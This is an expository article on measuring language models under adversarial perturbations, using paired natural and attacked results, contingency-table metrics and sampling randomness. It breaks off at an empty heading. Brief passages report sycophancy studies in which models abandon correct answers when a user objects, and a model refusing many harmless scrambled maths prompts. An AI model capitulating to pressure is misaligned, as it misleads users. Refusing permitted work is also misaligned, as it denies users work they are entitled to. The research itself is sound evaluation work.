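# Does a Prompt That Succeeds Under Attack Also Succeed Without One? Testing the Claim With Paired Results

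## The question and the ideas it rests on

Adversarial testing of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means changing a question in a way that should not affect the answer and checking whether the model still answers correctly. In one problem, someone flips a fair coin twelve times, and the first two flips come up heads. What is the probability of at least ten heads in all? At least eight of the other ten flips must be heads, which happens in 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the right answer is 7/128. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to the end of this problem saying that cats sleep for most of their lives. The model DeepSeek V3 answered 7/128 without the added sentence and 7/32 with it.

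The hypothesis is that if a model solves the attacked version of a question, such as the one with the cats, it also solves the plain version. A tester could then infer the plain result without running it. DeepSeek V3's wrong answer on the version with the cats does not count against the hypothesis, which covers only questions that the model solves under attack. A right answer with the cats and a wrong one without them would count against it.

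The reason to believe the hypothesis is that the attacked version contains the whole plain problem plus something extra that gets in the way, so it should be at least as hard. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this reasoning well. It takes problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scrambles the text by fixed rules, such as spelling every word backwards. It then gives the model the rule and instructs it to unscramble the problem before solving it. A model that reaches the right answer this way has presumably solved the unscrambled problem along the way, so giving it that problem directly should only save it work.

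This reasoning overlooks that an obstacle can keep affecting the model after the model has overcome it, because every word in a prompt can influence every word the model writes afterwards. Extra text can change how a model approaches a problem, and not necessarily for the worse. Rajeev and colleagues found that their added sentences more than doubled the length of the response in about 16% of cases for DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Longer reasoning could in principle correct a careless answer as well as spoil a good one. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems with up to twenty distractors in each, the distractors turned some wrong answers right, though they turned more right answers wrong. Logic alone therefore can't settle the hypothesis, which needs testing on actual models.

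The answer matters because researchers use results under attack as evidence of how a model will perform in ordinary use. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its attacks more as simulations of everyday users' typos and odd phrasings than as real attempts to break a model. If the hypothesis holds, a model that solves 80% of the attacked questions will solve at least those same questions without the attack, and the tester can skip the plain run. If it fails, a model with a good score under attack may still get some of those questions wrong in plain form.

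The gap between the two scores on recent models depends a good deal on the attack. Golikov and colleagues found the leading models largely resilient to their scrambling, except for Claude 4.6 Opus, which refused many of the scrambled prompts. Keyboard typos did more harm in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). They lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by only 4 percentage points on school maths in its standard mode, but by 23 points on a test of commonsense sentence completion in its thinking mode.

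### The terms

An item is one test question or request, which the model receives in two versions. The natural condition is the original item, with nothing in it to mislead the model. The adversarial condition is the same item after someone has changed it to make the model fail, while keeping the right answer the same. The word "adversarial" need not imply malice. Zhu and colleagues used "adversarial prompt" for both ordinary typos and deliberate attacks, and admitted that this stretched the term.

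Natural accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right in the natural condition, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right in the adversarial condition. Other papers use different names for these measures. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "accuracy" and "accuracy under attack", and *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses "clean accuracy" and "adversarial accuracy". The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 are useful for the history of these terms, but their scores describe models that are long out of date, such as Flan-T5 and the first generation of Llama.

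Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, gave 5,000 school-level maths problems to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and let it reason step by step. The model solved 95.0% of the original problems (its natural accuracy) and 78.0% after they inserted one irrelevant clause into each problem (its robust accuracy). The 17-point drop is a net figure. For every hundred problems, the model could have lost 17 correct answers and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 3. Only the second case would contradict the hypothesis. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to compare the two results for each problem.

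For task questions, attack success rate is the share of items solved in the natural condition that fail under attack. Rajeev and colleagues put 2,000 maths questions to DeepSeek V3, which got 382 wrong. They dropped those and attacked the remaining 1,618, with an attack budget of up to 20 attempts per question. The model failed 574 of these under attack, an attack success rate of about 35%. A rate calculated this way leaves out the questions the model got wrong without an attack, so it cannot show whether the model solves any of them under attack.

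The rate also depends on the budget, since more attempts give an attack more chances to work. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the best of ten attempts succeeds, so its rates are not comparable with those from a single attempt. A tester also cannot infer the rate from natural accuracy. In the same experiments, a version of Microsoft's small Phi model with extra training in reasoning solved more plain medical questions than the ordinary version (66.3% against 57.9%), but it also had a higher attack success rate (80.5% against 58.2%). *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* found that natural accuracy rose with model size, but attack success rate showed no general trend.

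Security researchers often use the phrase differently. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), attack success rate is the share of all attack attempts that produce a violation, and the calculation doesn't include a plain version of the prompt. "Success" there means that the attacker succeeded and the model failed. The distinction matters when the item is a harmful request. For ordinary task questions, success means that the model gave a correct or acceptable answer.

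The judge is whatever decides if a response counts as a success, and it may be a program, another model or a person. Golikov and colleagues used a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, and they counted a response that ran out of space as a failure. Under that rule, a refusal also counts as a failure, even if the model could have solved the problem. Rajeev and colleagues used a language model as the judge and instructed it to accept equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2.

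A judge also needs a correct answer key, which one example in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* seems to lack. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. The algebra gives 160 pounds for Bob and 40 for Jim. In the paper's table of example attacks, the model answers 171.43 to the plain problem and 160 after the attackers append a misleading question. The model therefore went from wrong to right, which contradicts the hypothesis, but the table lists this as a successful attack. A wrong answer key is the most likely explanation, because the pipeline attacked only questions that the model had supposedly solved already.

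### Which changes make a fair pair

The hypothesis compares two versions of one question, so both versions must have the same right answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, gives an example. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The attacked version adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, but Jessica is still 24. If the tester had instead made Jessica eight years older than Claire, the answer would be 26, and the two versions would be different questions. A model's success on one would then be poor evidence for or against the hypothesis.

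Qu and Gomes used both kinds of change. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three irrelevant clauses for each problem template, and they picked one by hand that made no difference to the calculation but was plausible enough to distract. They checked a random subset of the problems to confirm that the answer had not changed. They also used an existing problem set, GSM-P1, in which the extra clause adds a step to the calculation. Llama-3.3-70B scored 91.2% on that set. The irrelevant clause hurt its performance far more than the extra step did, reducing its score to 78.0%, but only the problems with an irrelevant clause can be fairly paired with the originals.

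This check matters most for attacks that a model writes. Rajeev and colleagues instructed their attacking model to preserve the meaning of each question and added a step in which it criticised its own revisions. But when they checked by hand the altered problems that DeepSeek R1 had apparently got wrong, only 60% were consistent with the original. The model's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were real (0.6 × 0.8). In the rest, either the question had changed or the model had not clearly failed.

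Golikov and colleagues avoided the difficulty by writing their changes as fixed rules, without using a language model. A change may not add a mathematical condition, remove a necessary one or introduce ambiguity. A program must be able to reverse it, and a person must be able to decode it with pen and paper. They also kept the numbers unchanged. Many other benchmarks change them, so when a model fails, it is unclear whether its reasoning or its arithmetic was wrong.

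An attack can make a question easier even if it leaves the right answer unchanged. Among other additions, Rajeev and colleagues tested a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. On a geometry problem with the answer 61, DeepSeek R1 answered correctly without this suggestion and gave 175 with it. If the right answer were 174, the same suggestion would be a hint. Typos carry a different risk, because a typo in a digit can turn the problem into a different one, though a typo in an ordinary word usually does not.

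### Sampling, temperature and the single run

A model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on another, because it generates text partly at random. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the step with the longer text, so an unlucky draw early in a calculation can change everything after it.

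Temperature controls how random the draw is. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Amazon's model-hosting service, defines it as "the amount of randomness injected into the response", on a scale from 0 to 1 for the Claude models that accept the setting. In the usual formula, a token i with score z_i has, at temperature T, the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks the first token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. As the temperature falls towards 0 this share approaches 100%, and a setting of exactly 0 means that the model always takes the likeliest token.

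Several current models do not let testers set the temperature to 0 to try to remove the randomness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and the other sampling settings. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message indicating that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1.

Even at a temperature of 0, a model does not give identical answers every time. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of the remaining variation to server traffic. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. *Understanding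 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

A single run of an item is therefore one random draw. The success probability is the chance that the model solves that item in that condition on any given run, and experimenters estimate it by repeating the run. Golikov and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem from commercial models and 16 from models with downloadable weights, and Rajeev and colleagues ran each version of their questions six times.

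The hypothesis can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, every right answer under attack comes with a right answer on the plain version, so a single contrary pair of runs refutes it. But a model that solves the plain coin problem nine times in ten will sometimes miss it by chance and still solve the version with the cats, and such a pair is very little evidence that the cats helped. The more useful reading, which a single pair of runs cannot test, is that on every item the model's probability of success is at least as high in the natural condition as in the adversarial one.

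## The four possible outcomes and the metrics built from them

Each item in a paired test has one result in the natural condition and one in the adversarial condition. Each result is a success or a failure, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows how many items had each outcome in a hypothetical test of 200 items, with one run per item in each condition.

| | Solved under attack | Failed under attack | Total |
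|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in plain form | a = 147 | b = 17 | 164 |
| Failed in plain form | c = 5 | d = 31 | 36 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | n = 200 |

The letter a stands for the number of items the model solved in both conditions, b for those it solved only without the attack, c for those it solved only under attack, d for those it failed both times, and n for the total. The hypothesis covers only the 152 items that the model solved under attack. It holds for 147 of them and fails for 5, though random sampling alone could produce five such cases.

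The main metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Natural accuracy = (a + b)/n = 164/200 = 82%
- Robust accuracy = (a + c)/n = 152/200 = 76%
- Gap between them = (b − c)/n = 12/200 = 6 percentage points
- Attack success rate = b/(a + b) = 17/164 = 10.4%
- Direct measure of the hypothesis = a/(a + c) = 147/152 = 96.7%

Items in cell *a* count towards both accuracies, so they cancel out of the gap between them. The direct measure of the hypothesis is the share of items solved under attack that the model also solved in plain form. On the strict reading of the hypothesis, this share must be 100%.

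The direct measure is easy to confuse with a/(a + b), the share of plain successes that survive the attack. That share is 1 minus the attack success rate, or 89.6% in the example. It describes how well success on the plain version predicts success under attack, whereas the hypothesis uses success under attack to predict success on the plain version.

The 96.7% figure is also less impressive when fairly compared with 82%, the share of all items that the model solves in plain form. If results in the two conditions were independent, the model would still solve about 82% of its robust successes in plain form.

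Equivalently, the hypothesis says that a model that fails the plain version also fails the attacked one. The matching measure is d/(c + d), or 31 of 36 items (86.1%). Both measures reach 100% exactly when c is zero, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Here, the five items counted in c are 3% of the robust successes and 14% of the plain failures.

### From natural accuracy to robust accuracy

A model's robust successes are the plain successes that survived the attack plus any robust-only successes. As a share of all items, that is

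robust accuracy = a/n + c/n

The surviving successes, a, are the plain successes multiplied by the share that survives, so a = (a + b) × (1 − attack success rate). Dividing by n and substituting gives

robust accuracy = natural accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) + c/n

In the example, 82% × 89.6% is 73.5%, and the five robust-only successes add 2.5 points, for a robust accuracy of 76%. A common shorter formula leaves out c/n, so it is exact only when c is zero. Here its result would be 2.5 points too low.

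A reader can also rearrange the full formula to recover c from three published numbers:

c/n = robust accuracy − natural accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

This works only if the researchers counted successful attacks item by item. For OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, Yang and colleagues report a natural accuracy of 0.8616 on film reviews, an accuracy under attack of 0.6637 and an attack success rate of 0.2297. The three numbers fit the short formula to four decimal places. There may have been no robust-only successes, or the researchers may have calculated the attack success rate from the two accuracies, which would make the fit automatic. Attacking only items the model had already solved would also leave c at zero.

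Two other rows in the same paper show why the rearranged formula needs care. For T5-11b, a model from Google, the accuracy under attack on news stories is 0.8469 and the attack success rate is 0.1531. These add up to exactly 1, as do the figures for the smaller T5-3b on a sentiment test (0.1563 and 0.8437). Someone probably subtracted the accuracy under attack from 1 without accounting for the items that the model had failed without an attack. If so, the rearranged formula is misleading when it gives robust-only successes on 6.7% of the items for T5-11b. The short formula gives an attack success rate of about 8% for that row, roughly half the printed figure.

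### What the two averages leave open

Suppose a paper gives only the two accuracies from the example, 82% and 76% of 200 items. Then a + b must be 164 and a + c must be 152, but c is still unknown. In terms of c, the other counts are a = 152 − c, b = 12 + c and d = 36 − c. None of the counts can be negative, so c can be any whole number from 0 to 36.

| Robust-only successes (c) | a | b | d | Attack success rate | Direct measure |
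|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 12 | 36 | 7.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 147 | 17 | 31 | 10.4% | 96.7% |
| 36 | 116 | 48 | 0 | 29.3% | 76.3% |

In the top row, the hypothesis holds for every item. In the bottom row, the model solves under attack every item it failed in plain form, which is the largest violation possible with these accuracies. The averages are the same in both rows, so we cannot use them to test the hypothesis.

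The same reasoning gives bounds for any pair of accuracies. Write N for natural accuracy and R for robust accuracy, both as proportions between 0 and 1. Then

max(0, R − N) ≤ c/n ≤ min(R, 1 − N)

If robust accuracy is higher than natural accuracy, the surplus can only come from robust-only successes, which explains the lower bound. The upper bound holds because every robust-only success is both a success under attack and a failure in plain form, so there cannot be more of them than of either. Since a/n = R − c/n, the bounds on the direct measure are

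max(0, N + R − 1)/R ≤ a/(a + c) ≤ min(1, N/R)

Averages settle the strict reading in a few extreme cases. If robust accuracy is higher than natural accuracy, the strict reading is false for those runs. If natural accuracy is 100%, it is true for those runs, because every prompt succeeded without an attack. If robust accuracy is zero, there are no successes under attack to test. In all other cases, a tester needs the paired results.

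*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports paired results for 1,000 school maths problems, each matched with a version that has different names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, attempted both versions in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing a program step by step and seeing the output of each step. Kutakh calls a problem "broke" if the model solved only the original, and "fixed" if it solved only the modified version. Those counts and the accuracies determine how many problems the model solved in both versions and how many it solved in neither.

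| Method | a | b ("broke") | c ("fixed") | d | a/(a + c) | c/(c + d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 961 | 18 | 5 | 16 | 99.5% | 24% |
| One program | 941 | 31 | 14 | 14 | 98.5% | 50% |
| Step-by-step program | 939 | 25 | 11 | 25 | 98.8% | 31% |

The result changed on 23 problems with reasoning in words and on 36 with the step-by-step program. The gap between the two accuracies does not show this difference, because it was 1.3 points for the first method and 1.4 points for the second. Kutakh therefore counted changes from success to failure separately from changes from failure to success. With the single program, the direct measure was 98.5%, yet the model solved the modified version of half the problems it had failed in their original form.

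These counts are weak evidence against the hypothesis. Most of the pairs are not fair, because changing a problem's numbers usually changes the right answer. Some pairs also share an original problem. One original, about someone who writes letters to pen pals, appears in eight pairs. The step-by-step method got it wrong in all eight but solved five of the modified versions, so this one problem accounts for 5 of the method's 11 fixes.

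Readers can calculate c without the whole table if a paper reports the two accuracies and the share of pairs in which the model solved both versions, a/n. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) altered each of 1,319 school maths questions in eight ways and reported all three figures. For GPT-4, the natural accuracy was 93.25%, the accuracy on altered questions was 85.58%, and the share solved in both versions was 81.54%. Subtracting 81.54 from 85.58 leaves 4.04% of pairs as robust-only successes, and dividing 81.54 by 85.58 gives a direct measure of 95.3%.

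LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker model from Meta, had almost the same share of robust-only successes. It solved 13.42% of the original questions, 8.12% of the altered ones and 3.97% in both versions, which leaves 4.15% as robust-only. But it had so few successes overall that its direct measure was only 48.9%, meaning that just over half of its successes on altered questions were on questions it had failed in their original form. That is still far above the 13.42% expected if the two results were unrelated.

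As with Kutakh's test, many of these pairs are not fair. Some changes reword the question or add a distracting sentence, but others replace the numbers or reverse the calculation. One removes a necessary fact, so the right response is to point out that it is missing. Both models are also long out of date.

The bounds can also show that published figures are inconsistent. Li and colleagues report that people solved 96.77% of the original questions and 98.75% of the altered ones. People must therefore have solved both versions in at least 95.52% of pairs (96.77 + 98.75 − 100). The reported figure for solving both is 92.11%, so the three numbers cannot all come from the same set of pairs.

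### When the hypothesis is true by definition

Under some definitions of robust accuracy, robust-only successes are impossible. Suppose a classifier f always gives the same label to the same input. Let x be an item with the right label y, and let S(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x, including x itself. If the item counts as solved under attack only when f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), then any item solved under attack must also have f(x) = y. The classifier therefore solves it in plain form too, so c = 0.

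Research on image classifiers commonly uses definitions of this kind. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, considered a classifier with two possible labels, −1 and +1. It computes a score f(X) for an input X, and the sign of the score is its answer. If the right label is Y, the product f(X)Y is positive when the answer is right, and the researchers count anything else as an error. The attacker may replace X with any input within a distance ε, including X itself, which is at distance zero. They define three kinds of error:

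- Natural error is the probability that f(X)Y ≤ 0.
- Robust error is the probability that some X′ within ε of X has f(X′)Y ≤ 0.
- Boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels X correctly but X lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the score is zero and the answer changes.

An input has a robust error if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if it gets it right but the attacker can push it across the boundary. These cases do not overlap, so

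robust error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error can't be negative, so robust error is never lower than natural error. In terms of the two-by-two table, natural error is d/n, boundary error is b/n and robust error is (b + d)/n, with c at zero. If c is not zero, natural error becomes (c + d)/n and the equation becomes

robust error = natural error + (b − c)/n

The added term is the gap between the two accuracies. It can be negative, which boundary error cannot.

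This guarantee applies to each item for a single model. When two models are compared, the one with better natural accuracy can still be less robust, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of zero. But every point is within ε of a strip with the other label, so the attacker can always change the answer, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack. This second classifier is less accurate but more robust, even though neither classifier has any robust-only successes.

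Tests of language models usually drop several of the conditions behind the guarantee:

- The classifier gives the same output every time. Language models often do not, even at a temperature of 0.
- The attacker's set includes the unchanged input. Most paired tests judge success under attack from the altered version alone.
- A single failure anywhere in the set counts as a failure under attack. Many tests run just one altered version of each item, or average the results over several.
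- Every input in the set has the same right label. A small enough ε is meant to ensure this for images, but a change to one word or digit can give a question a different answer.
- Comparing two labels is enough to decide whether the answer is right. Open-ended answers need a judge, which may treat the two responses differently.

Dropping any one of the first three is enough to make robust-only successes possible.

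Some attacks on language models keep part of this structure. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) instructed a model to rewrite a sentence so that the model itself would misclassify the result, for example by adding a smiley to a negative film review. In one version of the attack, they tried nine kinds of rewriting and kept one that produced a wrong answer, or the original sentence if none did. With a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, this rule would prevent robust-only successes, because whenever the model gets the original wrong, the final input is either the original or a rewrite that it also gets wrong. But the researchers ran GPT-3.5 with its default settings, under which answers can vary from run to run.

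A tester could restore the guarantee for any model by counting an item as solved under attack only if the plain run also succeeded. Robust accuracy in the example would then be 147/200, or 73.5%, which matches the short formula. The scoring rule alone would make the direct measure 100%, so that result would not be evidence about the model.

### Which published metrics hide robust-only successes

Researchers have built many other metrics from the same four counts. The table gives the most common ones and their values in the 200-item example. Names vary between papers, and "flip" has several meanings.

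| Metric | Formula | Example | What happens to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | (a + c)/n | 76% | Added to a |
| Performance drop rate | (b − c)/(a + b) | 7.3% | Subtracted from b |
| Attack success rate | b/(a + b) | 10.4% | Left out |
| One-way flip rate | b/n | 8.5% | Left out |
| Two-way flip rate | (b + c)/n | 11% | Added to b |
| Recovery rate | c/(c + d) | 13.9% | Visible |
| Share solved in both conditions | a/n | 73.5% | Visible if robust accuracy is also known |

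Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate to compare models with very different natural accuracies. It is 1 minus the ratio of robust to natural accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 30% both give 25%. The drop rate equals the attack success rate only when there are no robust-only successes (c = 0). Otherwise it is lower, because each robust-only success cancels out a natural-only one.

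A negative drop rate means that the model did better under attack, so c must be larger than b. GPT-4 had an average drop rate of −0.03 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so at least some of the runs behind that average must have included robust-only successes. When the drop rate is positive, there may or may not have been any. The metric also has no lower limit, because a model with very few plain successes can multiply its score by gaining a few more under attack. When the researchers took attacks designed for the model UL2 and used them on another model, Vicuna, one type of attack had an average drop rate of −0.70, with a standard deviation of 3.18. They also applied the metric to translation, where outputs are scored by degree and so can't be sorted into a two-by-two table.

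Flip rates may count changes in one direction or both. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compared 677 school maths problems with versions that had new character names or differently written numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". It defines a flip as a right answer to the original and a wrong one to the variant. A change from wrong to right counts as no flip, like a problem the model solved both times.

The flip rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a small Qwen model from Alibaba on 500 pairs of reasoning questions. It succeeded on only 119 of the plain versions, and 31 of those successes became failures under attack. The flip rate is therefore 6.2% of all pairs, but 26.1% of the pairs in which the model got the plain version right. Neither figure includes changes from wrong to right.

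A metric that leaves out c can make an attack look more damaging than the change in accuracy suggests. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult American contest for university students. Renaming changes neither the mathematics nor the answer, so the two versions can be fairly compared. Overall accuracy was about the same or slightly lower after the renaming. The researchers also looked at losses among only the problems a model had originally solved. Losses counted this way can be much larger than the fall in accuracy because newly solved problems do not offset them. In the 200-item example, with c at its maximum of 36, the attack success rate would be 29.3% while accuracy falls by only 6 points.

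Counting changes in both directions together causes a different problem, because it treats a corrected mistake the same as an abandoned right answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticised the usual practice of giving each model a single flip rate for this reason. They tested how eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond when a user disputes an answer and asks for it again. On arithmetic questions, they found that one model reworked the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any work. Both models could have the same two-way flip rate.

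Some studies avoid this by giving a separate rate for each starting point. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also tested models with users who objected to their answers. A small Qwen model abandoned 41.8% of its right answers but corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones (17 of 136). For a small Llama model from Meta, the figures were 43.1% and 14.0%. An attack success rate omits the second figure in each pair, the recovery rate. The test differs from an ordinary paired test because the model could see its first answer when it gave the second.

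Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, also separated originally right answers from originally wrong ones, but they counted any change of answer. Their rate for right answers is an attack success rate, because a right answer that changes becomes wrong. Their rate for wrong answers is only an upper limit on the recovery rate, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may change to another wrong one. Under an attack that randomly replaced, swapped or removed words, an average of 42% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones changed.

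The ambiguity largely disappears when there are only two possible answers. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, replacing words with synonyms changed 6.8% of its right answers and 49.1% of its wrong ones. Those changed wrong answers became right, unless the model stopped answering yes or no. The attack was designed to lower the model's stated confidence rather than to produce mistakes, which may partly explain why it corrected so many wrong answers.

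Other designs exclude robust-only successes from the start. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) labels only problems that a model solves with 100% accuracy in their original form. It then finds the rewritten version with the largest drop in accuracy, and calls the problem "robust" if the drop is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25. Because accuracy on the original is already 100%, no rewrite can score higher. This design suits a study of which solved problems are fragile, but it cannot show whether an attack ever helps.

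A category that looks like c may also measure something else. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) gave models an original maths problem, a modified version that the same method solves, and a modified version that requires harder techniques. One of its categories is for cases in which a model solves the hard version but fails the other two. These cases resemble robust-only successes, but they do not contradict the hypothesis because the hard version is a different problem.

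Natural accuracy, the attack success rate and a true recovery rate are enough to rebuild the whole table. In the example, a natural accuracy of 82% on 200 items means 164 plain successes and 36 plain failures. An attack success rate of 10.4% means that 17 of the 164 successes become failures under attack, and a recovery rate of 13.9% means that 5 of the 36 failures become successes. Although the model lost more than three times as many items as it gained, the recovery rate is higher than the attack success rate because it is a share of 36 items rather than 164.

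## How random sampling creates mismatches

Suppose that a model has a success probability of p on the plain version of an item and q on the attacked version. A tester runs each version once, and the two runs are independent, meaning that luck in one has no effect on the other. The model then solves both versions with probability pq, only the plain version with probability p(1 − q), and only the attacked version with probability q(1 − p). Averaging over all the items gives the expected shares:

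- Solved in both conditions: average of pq
- Natural-only successes: average of p(1 − q)
- Robust-only successes: average of q(1 − p)
- Failed in both conditions: average of (1 − p)(1 − q)

If an attack has no effect, a model might solve each item 80% of the time both with and without it (p = q = 0.8).

| | Solved under attack | Failed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in plain form | 64% | 16% |
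| Failed in plain form | 16% | 4% |

Although the attack has no effect, the model succeeds only under attack in 16% of pairs, and the attack success rate is 20%. The direct measure of the hypothesis is 64/80, so only 80% of successes under attack come with a success on the plain version, which equals the model's natural accuracy.

Random sampling can produce many mismatches in both directions and still leave the gap between the two accuracies correct on average. The expected difference between the rates of the two kinds of mismatch is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q, which is the difference in success probability. Here p = q, so the expected gap is zero.

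Items in a real test are not all equally hard, and this reduces the number of chance mismatches. When p = q on every item, the direct measure should be about the average of p² divided by the average of p. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, derived this ratio as the chance that a model which solves one wording of a question also solves another. The same algebra applies to two runs of one wording. They also put it in a form that is easier to interpret:

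direct measure = average of p + (variance of p)/(average of p)

If every item has p = 0.8, the variance is zero and the direct measure is 80%. If the model always solves half of the items and solves each of the others 60% of the time, its accuracy is still 80%, but the direct measure rises to 85%. If it always solves 80% of the items and never solves the others, the direct measure is 100%. So three models with the same accuracy can have different scores on the direct measure, even when they all face the same attack and it has no effect.

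If the hypothesis is true, q is no higher than p, so the probability of a robust-only success on an item is at most p(1 − p). The average of this probability over all items can't exceed N(1 − N), where N is the model's true natural accuracy. When N is 82%, this limit is 14.8%, or about 30 items in a test of 200. The earlier table of possible counts went up to 36 robust-only successes, which is more than chance would produce on average.

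### The chances behind the 200-item example

The counts in the 200-item example come from three groups of items. The model always solves 140 items, never solves 20, and sometimes solves the other 40. For those 40, it solves the plain version 60% of the time and the attacked version 30% of the time.

| Items | p | q | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 always solved | 1 | 1 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
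| 20 never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 uncertain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | | | 147.2 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 31.2 |

Rounding the last row gives the counts of 147, 17, 5 and 31. The attack helps on no item, and it halves the model's chance of success on the 40 uncertain ones. The hypothesis is therefore true of every item on the more useful reading, which compares success probabilities. Yet about five items will contradict the strict reading, because each uncertain item has a 12% chance of doing so (0.4 × 0.3). The chance that none of the 40 does is 0.88⁴⁰, or 0.6%, so a tester who applied the strict reading would reject a true hypothesis in more than 99 tests out of 100.

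If the tester replaced the attack with a second run of the plain items, the expected number of items solved only on the second run would be 40 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6. The attack halves the number of contradictions because it makes success on the second run less likely. A low count of robust-only successes can therefore come from either a damaging attack or a model that gives consistent answers.

A model with no randomness could produce the same table if it always solved 147 items in both versions, 17 only in plain form, 5 only under attack and 31 in neither. For that model, the attack really would help on five items. One run per condition can't distinguish the two models, but repeating both runs on those five items would. The model without randomness would again solve all five only under attack. For the other model, each item has only a 12% chance of repeating that result, and most likely none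 would.

### Repeated answers at ordinary temperatures

The uncertain items in the example are invented, but researchers have measured how often real models give inconsistent answers. Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers by the small model Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time. Neither answer comes from an attack, so if one is treated as the result under attack, the disagreements should split evenly, and about 3.3% of pairs would look like robust-only successes.

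Answers to two wordings of the same item disagreed 17.2% of the time. The rewordings were harmless, and other models and human annotators found that nearly all of them kept the meaning. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. Random sampling therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The rest must arise because the probability of success depends on the wording, and the new wording will be easier for some items.

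This is a problem for the hypothesis when an attack rewrites the question. Faghih and colleagues looked at school maths problems from GSM8K that a model had failed in their original wording. The median model solved 28% of them under most of the alternative wordings. Success on most wordings is better evidence than a single pair of results, which could be due to luck. But nobody designed these wordings to make the model fail, so they don't show how often an actual attack helps.

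*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in sequences of increasing length. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, and the model went on to count longer sequences correctly. Longer sequences are hardly easier to count, so comparing the two results would show a success on the harder item and a failure on the easier one. A robust-only success has the same pattern, though some slips could reflect a lasting weakness at one particular length rather than chance.

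Testers cannot always turn this randomness down. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for example, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default.

### Differences between runs at temperature 0

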